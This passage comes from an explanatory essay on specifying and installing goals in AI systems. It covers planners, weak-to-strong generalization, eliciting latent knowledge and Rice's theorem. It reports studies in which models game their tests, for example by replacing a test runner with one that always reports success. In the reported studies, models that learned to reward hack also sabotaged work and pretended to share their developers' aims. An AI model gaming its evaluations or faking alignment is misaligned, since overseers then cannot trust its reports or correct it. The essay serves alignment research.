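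*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on hard problems gave better results at every level of difficulty than training on easy ones. One of its models solved 97.5% of the easiest problems but only 32.5% of the hardest.

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions and could measure how much accuracy fell. Someone who trained an agent to count the primes below small numbers and then asked it for the count below 2^(2^100) could not measure that drop.

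### Giving the goal to a planner

A developer could instead train a model to predict what will happen in the world, and write a planner that searches for the actions that best satisfy a goal written as a formula. The agent then doesn't have to learn its goal from scores, and the developer can change the goal without retraining the model.

The planner still needs a connection between the formula and the model's predictions, and Millidge doubts anyone can write one by hand. If the developer trains the connection instead, it can be wrong in the same ways as anything else that is trained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model can then make the outcome worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

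A planner can also misjudge what is possible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and estimate whether each one is reachable. When these estimates are wrong, an agent may favour a target it can't reach. Better estimates let it reject bad targets, including some that serve the wrong goal.

Training the planner itself brings back the original problem. Suppose a developer trains it on a million formulas that each take less than an hour to evaluate. This could produce a planner that pursues whatever a formula defines, or one that does so only for short calculations and treats any formula that takes longer than an hour as worth 0. Both would get identical scores throughout training, but only the first would pursue Christiano's U.

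QACI's supporters treat choosing a goal and training an AI to pursue it as separate problems. Wei Dai asked one of them how reinforcement learning fits into QACI. The supporter didn't know how Leake planned to train the AI, but expected the method to be closer to reinforcement learning than to learning from labelled examples. Another reader replied that QACI is about which goal is safe, and that making an AI pursue the goal reliably is a different question. This is a reasonable way to divide the research, but it means QACI doesn't yet include a way to install its formula in an AI.

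### Putting the goal into words

A language model's pretraining text already covers primes, roots and moral philosophy, so a developer could state the goal in words. Whether the model then pursues that goal depends on further training, which can only reward good behaviour in cases that somebody can judge. The hope is that this further training only has to draw out what the model learned in pretraining, rather than teach it what the goal means.

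Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a large model, the student, on those flawed labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure, the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, as

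PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the supervisor is the small model and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, but students could recover more than 40% of the gap when their supervisors were closer to them in size.

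The students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Of the three kinds of task, this is the closest to goals that only people can judge.

A student can do better than its supervisor if the right answers follow a pattern it has already learned and the supervisor's mistakes are harder to predict. With unlimited data, the student could learn the mistakes too, and the PGR would fall to zero. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's accuracy that depend on the supervisor's quality, and also warns against training for too long.

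Later results depend heavily on the data and the method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on texts unlike those in training. A Llama student recovered 11% of the gap with the basic method and 0.5% with the confidence method. One way of combining three supervisors gave −29%, so the student did worse than a single supervisor, while the paper's own method recovered 75%. But the gap was only four percentage points, so recovering 75% of it was an improvement of three points.

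*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the supervisor and student were closer in size. This is discouraging for people who hope to supervise models far more capable than themselves.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it made no statistically significant difference.

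Some agents found shortcuts, such as running a program against tests when they were supposed to judge whether it was correct, and the researchers disqualified these entries. A more basic limitation is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server calculated the PGR from the correct labels each time. This kind of search is impossible without correct labels, so people whose goal has none would have to borrow a method that worked elsewhere. The result on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that such a method may not carry over.

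### Telling the truth or saying what people believe

Suppose a very capable model controls the watering and has inferred from many faint signs that the roots at the far end of the bed are dying. The sensor readings look fine, so the owner doesn't know. The owner could train a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Are the roots healthy?"

A truthful reporter would translate what the model has worked out. But the training could also produce a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever the owner would believe. In 2022, Christiano and others described the difficulty of getting the truthful reporter, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

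If the owner trains the reporter only on plants that have been dug up, the owner's beliefs about those plants are correct, and the truthful reporter and the human simulator get the same score. If the owner sometimes relies on misleading readings, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if the sensor misled the owner into getting 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, the truthful reporter agrees with 980 labels and the human simulator agrees with all 1,000. Correcting the 20 labels makes the scores equal, but the owner still has no reason to expect that training will produce the truthful reporter.

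The 2023 experiments are somewhat encouraging, because larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded them for agreeing. But the supervisors were small language models, and the students may have had little practice in predicting such models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at representing human behaviour, which would make human simulation easier to learn. The students had also read many correct human answers before the experiment, and it could be harder to draw out a model's knowledge of things that no person knows.

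### What models learn from cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on real coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list three measures that worked in that study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. A model can cheat in the same way and earn the same rewards with or without this prompt, but it learns different things for other situations, so the rewards alone determine little about what carries over.

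*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the wider misbehaviour and the benefit of inoculation prompting. It also tested whether training a model on synthetic documents could protect it by giving it a suitable belief about cheating. The model behaved as if it had acquired the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A model given a goal in this way could likewise pass behavioural tests even if the goal has little effect on what it learns next.

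Other experiments have found much less misbehaviour beyond cheating. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models, the models learned to cheat reliably, but only some of them became misaligned in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable tests. GPT-OSS-120b learned, for example, to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Training made both models cheat more on new tasks, especially ones that resembled the training tasks, but they showed essentially no other misalignment.

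One possible reason is that these models discovered the tricks themselves, while the earlier studies first trained their models on documents that described reward hacking. Learning many different tricks may also have given the models a set of techniques instead of a general attitude toward cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation prompting, instructing the models during training never to cheat under any circumstances. They expected the models to cheat anyway, because training rewarded it, and wanted to see whether learning to disobey a well-meant rule would lead to wider misbehaviour, but it didn't. When they added the instruction partway through training, cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the rule. The models had already learned to cheat, so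 this doesn't show that an instruction given at the start would fail, but it does show that telling a model its goal isn't enough if training keeps rewarding something else.

### Rice's theorem and systems built to be checked

Tests cover only some cases, and Melo and colleagues showed that no program can determine, for every trained model, whether it will behave acceptably on all inputs. Their result is a case of *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No program can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

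The proof uses the halting problem. Let A be a model that always gives acceptable answers. For any program p, we can write a new model that runs p first and, if p halts, answers every question as A would. If p never halts, the new model never answers, so it isn't acceptable. The new model is therefore acceptable exactly when p halts, so a checker that worked for every model would solve the halting problem. If never answering counts as acceptable, the same argument works with an unacceptable model in place of A.

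The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or a proof that one particular model is acceptable. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build models from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary models afterwards. For example, each layer of a feed-forward network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too.

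This guarantee can fail when an agent calls a language model in a loop, because the agent may keep calling the model forever even if the model finishes every answer. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a large enough computer could check everything a smaller one might do. Melo and colleagues reply that the larger computer would need an even larger one to check it, and that the work would be impractical anyway.

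Their approach also requires a judge for the outputs. A developer can easily write one for a rule such as "never open the valve for more than 20 minutes a day", and can build a controller that provably obeys the rule. But no program that reads only the sensor beside the dripper can determine whether the roots at the far end of the bed are healthy. The developer can prove that the controller follows certain watering rules, but not that those rules keep the roots alive, because that depends on how tomatoes respond to watering.
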